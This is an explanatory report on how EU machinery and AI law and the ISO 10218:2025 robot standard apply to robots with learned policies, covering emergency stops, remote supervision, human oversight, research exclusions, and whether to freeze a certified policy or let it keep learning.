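The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess self-evolving safety components, among other products. It doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a model that a manufacturer trained once and then froze. A person detector that keeps learning and slows the arm when someone approaches would need the assessment, but a policy for folding towels probably wouldn't if a fence and a fixed speed limiter protect people whatever the policy does.

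The general rules on stopping also require machines, with few exceptions, to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Manufacturers may use it only as a backup to other protection, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Losing the power supply or network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against any plan that relies on someone watching a screen all night.

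The rules on remote supervision cover autonomous mobile machines, such as a robot that drives around a warehouse, but not an arm bolted to a table. Where supervision is relevant, the machine must send the supervisor an accurate view of its operation and warn of dangerous situations. It must not run if the supervision function is inactive. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, since the regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance".

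The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the working area, directly or on camera, to do so. Detailed corrections like those HIL-SERL's operators made would therefore need a separate remote-control mode. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders.

### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

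Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act set duties for AI systems the act classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice unusual behaviour, override its output and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

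Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The act calls this a feedback loop. A robot has one if its success evaluator marks failed attempts as successful and those attempts are then used to train the next policy.

These two articles will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the act's duties don't apply. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk rules start on the same date for other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment.

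EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation's safety requirements apply in full, although no harmonised standards on AI exist under it yet. Until they do, manufacturers may use standards that the EU recognises under the AI Act. The European Commission has proposed a further amendment to the regulation, on digitalisation and common specifications. The Council of the EU (2026) has published a text of the amendment, so a team should check the latest version of the regulation.

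Not every learned policy counts as high-risk. Under the 2026 changes, a system that only assists users, optimises performance or automates work does not perform a safety function. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. Fixed limits that keep a policy's mistakes harmless may therefore affect how the law classifies the policy.

### Laboratories, factories and homes

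ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including fences, tools and the space people share with the robot. The standard deals with stops, speed and force limits, and cybersecurity, but it doesn't provide a way to certify a policy that keeps changing. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

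| Rules | Laboratory run | Factory | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Excludes machines specially built for research and temporary laboratory use | Applies | Applies, unless the robot falls under the exclusion for household appliances |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Exclude systems built solely for research, and most development before sale | Corresponding machinery rules due by 2 August 2028 | Could apply directly from 2 August 2028 to some robots outside the Machinery Regulation |
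| ISO 10218:2025 | Useful guidance for an industrial arm | Written for this setting | Outside its scope |

The exclusions for research are narrower than they look. A laboratory that buys an ordinary industrial arm can't assume that it counts as "specially designed" for research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in its marked-up text that the exclusion for development before sale doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial in a customer's shop. Employers also have duties under workplace safety law, even if the robot is excluded from other rules.

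A company that builds a robot installation for its own use in a factory counts as the manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties, even if it never sells the installation.

The rules for a home robot depend on the type of product, and it is uncertain how authorities will classify a general-purpose one. The exclusion for household appliances applies only if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. If the radio-equipment law covers the robot, the AI Act could apply directly, but only if the AI is a safety component and the product requires an outside assessment. Private owners have no duties as users under the AI Act, so the companies that make and sell a home robot are mainly responsible for its safety.

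### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

A manufacturer can freeze the policy after certification or let it keep learning within fixed limits. With a frozen policy, the robot in use runs the same software the assessors tested. Engineers can reproduce a fault by running that version again, and faulty overnight training can't spread to other robots. Freezing also avoids the risk that further learning counts as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. An unplanned change can qualify if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and calls for new protective measures, and whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

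Continued learning can be justified because wear and changing surroundings can make certified software less reliable even if nobody updates it. The law allows some room for planned learning, since both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define a substantial modification as a change that the manufacturer or provider did not foresee or plan. A manufacturer can describe in advance what may change, within what limits, and which tests each version must pass. US medical-device regulators already accept a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan.

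The amount of work lost to testing often decides which option makes sense. Suppose an update would raise the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the robot loses about 430 successes while it runs the 480-attempt gate. At 76 episodes an hour, a single robot would need almost five days of continuous work to make up the loss. A fleet of 96 robots that shares one test would need little more than an hour.

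In a factory fleet, it is usually best to freeze the policy between releases, collect data from all the robots, and train and test a new version separately. The robots adapt more slowly this way, but every version in use has passed its tests. Learning on each robot is harder to justify in homes, where each robot would end up running its own untested version and children or visitors may be nearby. For home robots, the manufacturer should keep the policy frozen by default and allow only small corrections that the robot can discard.

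Safety functions need a stricter rule in every setting. The emergency stop, the speed and force limits, and any program that detects people should stay fixed while the robot learns. If one of them has to change, the manufacturer should treat it as a new safety component, assess it again, and install it with the robot switched off.
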